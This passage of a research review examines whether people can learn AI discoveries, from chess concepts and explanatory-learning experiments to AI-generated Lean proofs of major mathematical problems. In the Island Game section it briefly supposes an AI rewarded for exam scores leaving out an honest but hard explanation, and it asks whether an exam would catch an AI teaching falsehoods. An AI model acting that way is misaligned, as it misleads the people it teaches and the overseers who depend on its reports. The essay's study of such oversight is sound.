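People may still be unable to learn a concept that passes the filter, because the student was an earlier version of the same program, with the same kind of internal representation, and could go through the examples 50 times without getting tired. The search was also biased towards simple ideas in other ways, since it looked only for sparse directions and for one concept behind each plan. The researchers note that a plan may combine several concepts, and that the network may hold concepts in forms their method cannot find.

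This selection made sense for a study of whether teaching is possible, because world champions have little time and randomly chosen concepts would have wasted most of it. But a person who relies on an AI's advice can't choose concepts this way. If a recommendation about the lake depends on a concept that would have failed the filter, teaching the councillor a different concept that passed won't help her check the recommendation.

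### Later work on chess concepts

Schut and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers, which are private. However, they published all the example positions from the human experiment. Another team could give these positions to new players and include a control group, without needing access to AlphaZero. None of the later studies described here did this.

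In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) applied a related method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. He found features that seemed to concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks. But when a simple classifier used the features to identify positions from the program's preferred lines, only 58 per cent of its picks were correct. He did not try to teach the features to anyone.

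A machine's concept may also fail outside the positions the machine trained on. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different network, which plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but falls towards amateur level when the pieces start in a shuffled order. The paper points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard positions. A person might learn a concept from such a network, pass an exam on ordinary games, and then find that the concept fails in unfamiliar positions.

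Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's ideas through puzzles rather than words, but two studies from 2026 put engines' ideas into words. In one of them, *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) tested written strategies on human and AI players. They found language a promising way to convey strategies, but reported that descriptions made up only of concepts had limitations.

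In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation was a short program that checks a position for a feature, such as a lead in material. They tested each program on 24 new positions: eight that followed the better move, eight that followed a weaker one, and eight near misses, in which a good line had later gone wrong. Its score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3 per cent when asked directly, but 30 per cent, the best result of the eight models, when it first built a library of features that distinguished winning positions from losing ones.

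That is a large improvement, but tossing a coin for each position would average about 35 per cent under the same rule. The explanations often failed to capture what made the better positions better, and many of the features were familiar to any club player. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the new method's in 60 per cent of 232 choices, but the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev did not test whether reading the explanations improved play. They also note that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's own reasoning, so a high-scoring explanation could still be wrong about why the engine chose the move.

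## Experiments on whether machine-made explanations improve people's performance

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three standards that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, set in 1988 for programs that learn from data. A program meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. The strong standard also requires it to express what it has found in symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong standard requires it to teach people what it has found, and those people must then do better than people who have only studied the data.

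Writing rules down does not guarantee that people will understand them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions early programs that learned to judge chess endgames with decision trees, which are branching lists of questions. The trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

The ultra-strong standard resembles Armstrong's exam, since both judge a lesson by what the listener can then do with new cases. Armstrong did not need a comparison group, because he chose questions on which someone who had learned nothing would score 50 per cent. Michie's test needs one, because people may work out the answers from the data without help. Ai and colleagues therefore calculate

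explanatory effect = score after an explanation − score after self-study

and call an explanation harmful if the result is below zero.

### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their measure on school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, including some whose answers the passage only implies. In their version, people briefly study a set of logical rules and are then tested on new, randomly chosen cases without being able to see the rules. They define the rules' comprehensibility as people's average accuracy on those cases.

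In the main experiment, 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück received observations about made-up chemicals. A program called Metagol had learned from a few examples which pairs would react exothermically, or give off heat. Its four rules had the same structure as the definition of a grandparent, but the chemical names hid this. Twenty-two of the students first tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen of them wrote down an answer, and one got it right.

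The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Some of the rise may have come from practice, because the two tests were alike. The rest of the students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33 afterwards. The rules alone therefore probably raised scores by closer to 2.6 points than 3.5, which is still a large effect.

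The starting score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, and guessing on those alone would average 2.5 correct answers. Students may have said they did not know, or applied wrong rules of their own. In Armstrong's exam, where everyone must answer yes or no, uninformed students would score higher and the gap would be smaller.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. They conclude that some concepts are hard for people to find but easy to use once someone explains them. But the students had an advantage because they all had a good background in logic and already understood another relation with the same structure. A concept found by a machine might not resemble anything they knew.

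In a separate experiment with 78 students, the researchers tested whether an extra concept makes rules easier to follow. Defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules without the concept of a parent, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, but only three with it. Students given the shorter version scored about 1.6 points higher out of 7 when the terms had meaningless names and students had not yet tried to say what the terms meant. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09), and the other conditions showed no general benefit. A new concept can therefore make an explanation much shorter without saving the learner much effort.

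### An explanation that lowered scores

Ai and colleagues looked for explanations that do harm. They began with noughts and crosses, where the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played it well, and pupils at a German school could not take in so much information. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island, or three that share a resource. The winning sets correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

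A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule uses pairs, where a pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning set whose third place is empty. The player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can then block only one. To win in three moves, the player first makes a pair that the opponent has to block and that lets the player's next move create two.

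The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose initial scores were near the average. All of them practised on nine positions and saw the right answers, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. In the final test, those who had seen explanations did better on two-move wins, about the same on one-move wins and worse on three-move wins. A similar trial with students had only nine people in its main analysis and no significant result.

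To explain this pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window*, a range within which an explanation can help. Its first limit concerns how hard a rule is to learn. They picture the learner as searching through all the rules that could be built from the available parts. For a rule with *n* clauses, or separate statements, the number of possibilities is

*m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here *m* is the number of patterns a clause can follow, *p* is the number of basic ideas and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game had four patterns, two ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, so each clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which give about 34 billion. From people's written answers, the researchers estimated that the online group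 could manage two clauses and the students four. They think the three-move explanation did harm because people learned only part of it.

The second limit is on the effort of using a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to process. An explanation brings no benefit unless it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. Counting pairs saves a player from working through the opponent's replies. The rule for one-move wins is just to find a move that wins, which people would do anyway.

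The evidence for this window is thin, and Ai and colleagues present both limits as conjectures. They used a limit on how many clauses people could learn to explain low scores in an experiment, but they estimated that limit from the same experiment, and only one rule exceeded it. A better test would measure the limit in one group and use it to predict which rules would harm another group's performance. The limit may also depend on how the material is divided. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that a series of smaller explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting lists.

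If the harm is real, the AI in Armstrong's exam could lose reward by giving an honest lesson on something too hard to learn. The three-move explanation was correct, but people scored lower than they would have without it. An AI rewarded for exam results would get more reward by leaving that explanation out, even if the subject were important.

### Explanations written by language models

In these early experiments, people turned the program's rules into readable explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new topic. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this with language models. A logic program learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two coding models then described its rules in plain English, and a reasoning model combined their descriptions into one explanation.

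The strategy was to choose the test that rules out the most possibilities whatever its result. Suppose any one of eight gates could be faulty. A test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven gives 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would give, with the best available test counting as 1.

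The study recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three, so the questions about pipes and lists tested whether people could apply it beyond circuits.

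The three groups' scores did not differ significantly on any subject. Further analysis suggested that the experts' explanations had helped people who did well on their first trial. In this subgroup, readers of the experts' text beat the self-taught by about one standard deviation on circuits, while readers of the models' text did no better than the self-taught. This is weak evidence, because the researchers found it by exploring the data after the main comparison had shown no significant difference. The subgroup had only 56 people, divided among three conditions, and a single trial is a noisy measure of ability.

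The language models' ratings had suggested a different result. Three models had scored the explanations on qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They gave the automated explanations higher ratings than the hand-made ones from the earlier experiments, including those for the Island Game, some of which had helped people. Ai and colleagues think the judges failed to penalise explanations that were too complex for the task. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations. But if developers choose explanations by similar ratings, they may keep choosing ones that are too long.

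Some of the highly rated explanations were also wrong. For the second of three teaching tasks, several did not account for the circuit's structure, so the researchers picked a correct one. It was sensible to avoid teaching people mistakes, but a fourth group given a faulty explanation would have directly tested Armstrong's idea. A correct explanation brought no measurable gain over self-study. If people had absorbed an incorrect one equally poorly, their scores would have been similar, and the exam would not have revealed the error.

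### A strategy passed from person to person

The exam tests the person whom the AI has taught, but most people learn from other people. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied whether a machine's strategy could survive being passed on. The 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network of linked positions, where each link raised or lowered their score. A player who always took the best immediate reward could collect at most 2,000 points, while one who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and collect up to 2,650.

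The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the better strategy through practice. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous one and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, copied the moves and tried the same networks themselves. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to learn from. Nobody passed on a written explanation, and players did not know which of their predecessors were machines.

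In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people used the better strategy in every later generation, but it died out in the other 6. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The populations that began with machines outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points per network in the first generation after the machines and 229 in the last, although the estimates are too uncertain to show how fast the advantage faded.

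Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people:

- People are unlikely to find it themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
- They can see that it works better than what they already do.

The third condition made a large difference in the researchers' computer simulation, where machines had a lasting effect when simulated learners copied the most successful player but not when they copied one at random. In the experiment, people could compare average scores, and 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine. The councillor would have no such scores for an AI's account of next year's water levels.

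The researchers also adjusted the task until it met the conditions. In pilot versions, people either found simple strategies without help or could not learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The 9 populations out of 15 that succeeded therefore did so with a strategy chosen to be learnable, much as the chess study taught only concepts that another AI had been able to learn.

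The choice of networks also favoured the lesson. Before the experiment, the researchers discarded the 9 per cent of networks in which taking the best immediate reward beat seeking out losses. This gave the game a clear best strategy, but it meant that no participant saw a network where the lesson was bad advice. Someone who concluded that taking early losses is always best would have done well in every round, but might have lost points on the discarded networks.

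Brinkmann and colleagues contrast their strategy with AlphaFold's discoveries. People have learned new ways to play Go from AI, but AlphaFold's success has not given biologists a comparable new intuition for how proteins fold. The researchers therefore class its discoveries as unlearnable so far. People can still use the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that a public database holds AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But an exam would test whether people can predict the next structure, and looking structures up does not teach them to do that.

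This classification is a judgement about what has happened since AlphaFold appeared, not the result of trying to teach people. Christiano and colleagues suggested that predicting can take much less computation than explaining. If so, people may lack new intuitions partly because nobody has yet extracted anything from AlphaFold that a teacher could use.

### A difference that eye doctors had not noticed

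Before researchers can teach people what a neural network has found, they often have to work it out themselves. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, did this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can tell from these photographs whether a patient is male or female, although eye doctors cannot and had not known that there was a visible difference.

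The researchers trained a network on this task and then studied two kinds of picture. One kind marked the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer, and the other was a photograph altered so that the network would classify it as more male or more female. From these, they listed 14 possible differences, such as that men's blood vessels have more branches. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differences were statistically significant. Five of the nine were confirmed in another 400 photographs. In men, the vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

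They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. The lesson took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice questions with feedback. Each question showed a male and a female retina, and participants had to pick the male one. Participants took a test of 100 such pairs, without feedback, before and after the lesson.

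| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Under the score model used for the councillor, someone who knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 66 per cent. The researchers' own small network was about as accurate and would rank the male image higher in 66 to 73 per cent of pairs, depending on the source of the photographs. Another team's network, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, reached 97 per cent in that team's tests. People therefore learned roughly as much as they could have learned from the small network, but retinal photographs contain far more information about sex than that.

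They may not have learned it from the five differences. No group practised with feedback but skipped the presentation, so some people may have picked up other clues. The differences are also small. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, someone who relied only on an exact count of the branching points would be right on only about 58 per cent of pairs. The researchers also did not show that their network relies on the five differences, which people had guessed from its pictures and then checked against photographs. This hardly matters to a doctor, because the differences are real. But if the purpose were to check the network's reasoning, a high score would show that people had learned something true about retinas, not necessarily what the network had learned.

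The lesson also covered only healthy eyes. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that the eyes of men and women with diabetic damage may differ in further ways, so the clues from the lesson might be either more useful or less useful in a clinic.

### What made knowledge learnable

A discovery that is very hard to make can be quick to learn. One student in 22 found the chemical rules, one person in 600 found the better route through the networks, and eye doctors had missed the difference in retinas. Yet in each case, many people improved in less than half an hour. Delavari and colleagues compare their result to a well-known study of chick sexing, which means telling male from female day-old chicks. Once someone pointed out the right feature, novices did as well as professionals who had spent years learning the job.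 If machine discoveries are often this quick to learn, an exam could cover more of an AI's knowledge than the difficulty of the research would suggest.

The number of things a person has to combine seems to matter more. The strategy for the networks fits into one sentence, and each clue in the retina can be used on its own. A three-move win requires several steps in the right order, and a player who remembers only some of them may choose a worse move than before. The pilot strategies that nobody could learn also required long sequences. However, none of these experiments varied only the length of an explanation. A three-move win has a longer rule but is also a harder problem, and the experts' text on circuits differed from the language models' in more than length.

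Prior knowledge helped only when the new material built on it. Years of reading retinal images gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, because they had never needed to notice the relevant differences. The grandmasters could use their knowledge of chess to interpret AlphaZero's moves. A town choosing someone to take the exam should therefore look for experience with the particular patterns the AI describes, though the town may not know what they are until the lesson begins.

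In all of these experiments, the researchers believed the lessons were true. Except for the retinal differences, they also knew the right answers beforehand, so they could write the lessons and questions themselves. The experiments show that people can use some machine-made knowledge to answer questions correctly, but they do not measure how often an exam would catch a machine that taught something false.

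### Feeling, explaining and doing

An exam would be unnecessary if people could say whether they had understood. Some studies suggest that their impressions are a reasonable guide. Muggleton and colleagues review an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in which people answered questions using the same kind of information laid out as tables, trees or rules. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and also found them easiest to use. Lim and colleagues (2009) found that explaining why a system had acted as it did improved people's understanding of the system and their trust in it. But these people were judging explanations that they could use successfully, and their impressions may be less reliable when an explanation is beyond them.

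The retinal study shows that practice scores, a common source of confidence, can overstate what people have learned. The non-experts got 80 per cent right in practice but only 66 per cent in the test that followed. The practice pairs may have been easier, or the feedback may have helped people only while they were receiving it. Practice scores were similarly misleading for the students in Turkey who practised with an ordinary chatbot.

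Being able to put knowledge into words is a better sign, though an incomplete one. In Muggleton and colleagues' experiment on family relations, students who correctly named the grandparent relation averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 7. Those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.0, so they still understood a good deal. Some of them had said "grandson" or "grandfather", which is close enough to answer many of the questions.

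In the Island Game, people who described a one-move or two-move win well usually chose the right move. Nobody described a three-move win well, but the students chose the right move in about 70 per cent of the three-move positions that the researchers asked them to explain. In the network populations that began with machines, only 30 to 50 per cent of people wrote that a player should accept early losses. Others may have followed the strategy without being able to state it, or may not have thought to mention it.

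An examiner who accepted only good explanations would therefore fail some people who could use what they had learned. Judging explanations by how good they sound would instead pass some people who couldn't. The language models made a similar mistake when they gave high ratings to explanations that left people no better at finding a fault.

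## Mathematical proofs accepted before anyone understood them

When an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a formal proof checker can confirm every step mechanically, so mathematicians don't have to rely on how good the argument sounds. Between September and December 2026, AI systems settled several famous problems with proofs checked this way, and mathematicians accepted some of the answers before anyone could explain them. Researchers can observe the learnability ceiling directly in these cases, because the answers are not in doubt and the open question is how much of the reasoning people can learn.

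### What a proof checker confirms

The kernel, a small part of the Lean program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean's check before they publish. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three results on fluids in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

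Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether or not anyone can follow it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published on 12 November to ask about any AI-made Lean proof. They are whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can answer all but the first, which needs a person.

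Suppose an AI tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The proof would then be trivial, and the kernel would accept it even though nobody would learn anything about primes from it.

To rule this out, a person has to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. Loeffler and Stoll wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The AI that later proved the hypothesis therefore had no part in wording it, just as neither AI chooses the questions in Armstrong's exam.

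Checking every step is not the same as understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, observes that mathematicians sometimes verify a proof line by line and still feel that they don't fully understand it. He gives two proofs that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof consists of multiplying out

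(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this, but the formula seems arbitrary. The other proof treats *a*² + *b*² as the squared length of the complex number *a* + *bi*. Multiplying two complex numbers also multiplies their lengths, and the formula follows. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but a student who knew the second could probably answer more new questions. Avigad argues that understanding consists of such abilities, which is close to the idea behind Armstrong's exam.

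### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians wondered whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations, and in September OpenAI's agents proved that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. They found a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. OpenAI published the proof as a 166-page paper, together with a version in Lean.

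In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that mathematicians generally accept the result as correct because the Lean code compiled. But he added that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complained that it does not distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain how its ideas relate to other work. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, also found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the proof.

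These readers were experts, and the paper used the ordinary language of their subject. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* suggests that the paper was missing what a mathematician learns by spending months on a problem, trying many approaches and finding out why most of them fail. That experience affects how the mathematician writes the final paper, including which steps to emphasise. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. The agents may have gathered something similar during their 88 hours of work, but little of it reached the paper.

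A mathematician who knew only that the proof exists could answer the original question and hardly any others. Buckmaster, who was also working on the problem, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. People, or other machines, would need to be able to use the ideas in the proof to get that benefit.

### A written proof that differs from the checked one

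People who want to understand the Navier–Stokes result will mostly read the paper, but Lean has checked only the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper with the code and found that their arguments differ. Readers may therefore be studying reasoning that no checker has confirmed.

In one small example, the researchers wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the right factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the proof into Lean. The model used the right factorisation, and its code compiled. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would learn a false factorisation. At *x* = 0, it gives −1, but the true value is 1.

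This follows naturally from how AI systems produce Lean proofs. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has an error, the AI has to find a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues examine two passages in OpenAI's proof. The first concerns the smoothness of the solution to an equation. The paper controls the solution's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of a known function, but the closest theorem in the code needs *m* + 5. That theorem assumes more, so it does not establish the paper's claim. The second passage is part of an argument that two solutions must be identical. A key bound in the paper depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, but the code's version also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place and is proved by a different method.

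Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and the researchers do not claim that it is. The one about derivatives looks harmless. The paper's version requires the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies *k* to be finite, which it is. The code uses a fourth power instead of a third, and that sum is also finite. The main theorem is true in any case, but a reader cannot assume that Lean has confirmed any particular step in the paper.

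The researchers call comparing the two versions by hand "delicate and highly time consuming", although GPT-6 Astra needed only about three minutes to describe each mismatch once they had directed it to the passage. They also argue that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully into Lean is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about all possible texts, so people can still carefully compare one paper with its code. Having an AI translate the code back into English would not avoid the work, because someone would then have to check that translation.

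An exam could find some of these errors. In the small example, a student who had learned the faulty proof would give the wrong value at *x* = 0, and simple arithmetic would expose the mistake. For harder questions, Lean could supply the answer key if someone had stated each question correctly in its language. Few subjects have such a reliable way to mark exams on knowledge that is new to everyone.

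### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the prime numbers. It states that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the primes are spread out about as evenly as anyone could expect. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed over about six weeks with an internal version of the company's model Claude.

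He published a short statement and about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A person reading full-time at ten seconds a line would need 24 years to read it once.

Computers checked the proof far faster. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and ran two independently written proof checkers, one taking about 28 minutes and the other a little over three. He confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the hypothesis it was meant to prove. Other software matched the proof's conclusion to the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. On 21 November, the day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof.

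Alpöge himself did not fully understand the proof. He had directed the search towards a promising approach, but by his own account Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, and some of the methods came from outside his field. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which he admitted that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

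Some mathematicians objected to accepting a result in this form. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof did not answer it. Brian Conrad of Stanford considered it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. But the release let many people start work on an explanation at once, and they made quick progress.

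The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a different proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. People could read it, but about eight hours later Vakil added that several readers, using AI models, had reported problems in the argument. For a few days, the only proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians could rely on was one they could not read.

### Progress in explaining the Riemann proof

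On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version of the original code that is 99.6 per cent shorter, along with a longer one that is easier to read. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the short proof keeps the original's five main results and has passed independent checks. The rh-lean-roadmap project and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki then each produced a long exposition in ordinary mathematical language. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*.

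The table shows roughly how long it would take to read each version once, assuming ten seconds per line of code and half an hour per page of mathematics.

| Version | Length | Hours to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 17.4 million lines | about 48,000 |
| Sernau's more readable code | about 300,000 lines | about 830 |
| Sernau's shortest code | 76,000 lines | about 210 |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | about 840 |
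| Naskręcki's exposition | 1,155 pages | about 580 |
| Holtz's note | 6 pages | about 3 |

Reading time is a poor measure of the effort needed to study a proof. The 76,000-line version is probably harder to learn from than the 300,000-line one, because its creators compressed the code. A specialist might also spend a week on one difficult page. Even so, the fall from 24 years to a few months is too large to result from these assumptions.

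Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had estimated that mathematicians working together could get a readable account under 10,000 pages, or perhaps even under 1,000, according to WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Naskręcki got close to 1,000 pages within about ten days of the release. AI did much of the work on both long expositions, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. The expositions could differ from the code, the same kind of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found, whereas the original release had no written proof that could differ from it.

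The shorter accounts convey the main ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps. One idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by a large quantity but cannot themselves be large. A simple example with whole numbers shows how such a conflict can be useful. If a number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000, it must be 0.

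Holtz's six pages cover a different part of the argument. She defines a weighted sum over primes and evaluates it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). If an average of these values stays below a certain rate of growth, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum swing too far. Holtz doesn't prove in her note that the average stays below that rate, but leaves this to the Lean code. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) calls this inequality the hardest part of the proof.

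Someone who had mastered the note could explain why the inequality implies the hypothesis, but would have to take the inequality on trust. Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, so people already rely on one AI to help explain another's work.

By early December, some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. No journal had yet published a complete account that people could read. Nobody has tested the experts on the proof, so the only evidence of how well anyone understands it is what experts say about themselves and one another.

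### A five-page counterexample

A proof that people could not find for decades can be short. On 2 December Anthropic released a paper in which an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, such as a line or plane through the centre, whose points stay within it when the rule moves them. For example, when a globe turns by a few degrees, points on its axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles are defined. It asks whether every bounded operator on such a space has an invariant subspace other than the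 centre point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. It starts from finite-dimensional spaces and uses nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. A simple one moves (*a*, *b*, *c*) to (0, *a*, *b*), then to (0, 0, *a*), then to zero. The construction links larger and larger spaces of this kind, with small adjustments, and the limiting operator is the counterexample. Operators on finite-dimensional complex spaces with more than one dimension always have invariant subspaces, so the hard part is making sure the limit has none.

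The formal statement needed a careful check here too, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may have no meaning. A proof about a Banach space could have compiled without settling anything new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed that the code is about Hilbert spaces, rebuilt the proof independently and ran it through three checkers.

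Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed its argument and improved its presentation before release. This fits the experiments in which people quickly learned rules that hardly anyone could find. But only a reader with the right training can get through the five-page paper quickly, and nobody has measured how long specialists need to learn the idea well enough to use it elsewhere.

### Badly explained or too complex

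Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof that fluids without viscosity can develop infinite speeds. Next came a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force, whose readable version was incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

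Such a ranking describes an explanation as it stands on a particular date. The Riemann proof has already moved up the scale, while the invariant subspace paper started near the top. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is harder to place because, although it is in English, its readers had to work out for themselves which parts mattered.

Before the Riemann proof appeared, Litt drew a related distinction in an interview summarised in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. People might fail to understand a proof because its author explained it badly, or because it was too complex to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work on a badly explained proof, with help from AI. He thought a proof that was too complex would make them more confident in something they already believed, but would otherwise change their work little.

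At first it is hard to tell whether a proof is inherently difficult or just poorly presented. On 20 November the Riemann proof looked as if it might take a lifetime to understand. Five days later, it was clear that most of its length came from poor presentation. The proof of one of OpenAI's October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, ran to 49 pages, but Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he could summarise the argument in half a page.

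Not every proof becomes simpler. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, by checking a very large number of cases. Tao points out that nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof. One may still exist, but mathematicians who wanted to understand the theorem have had to do without it for fifty years.

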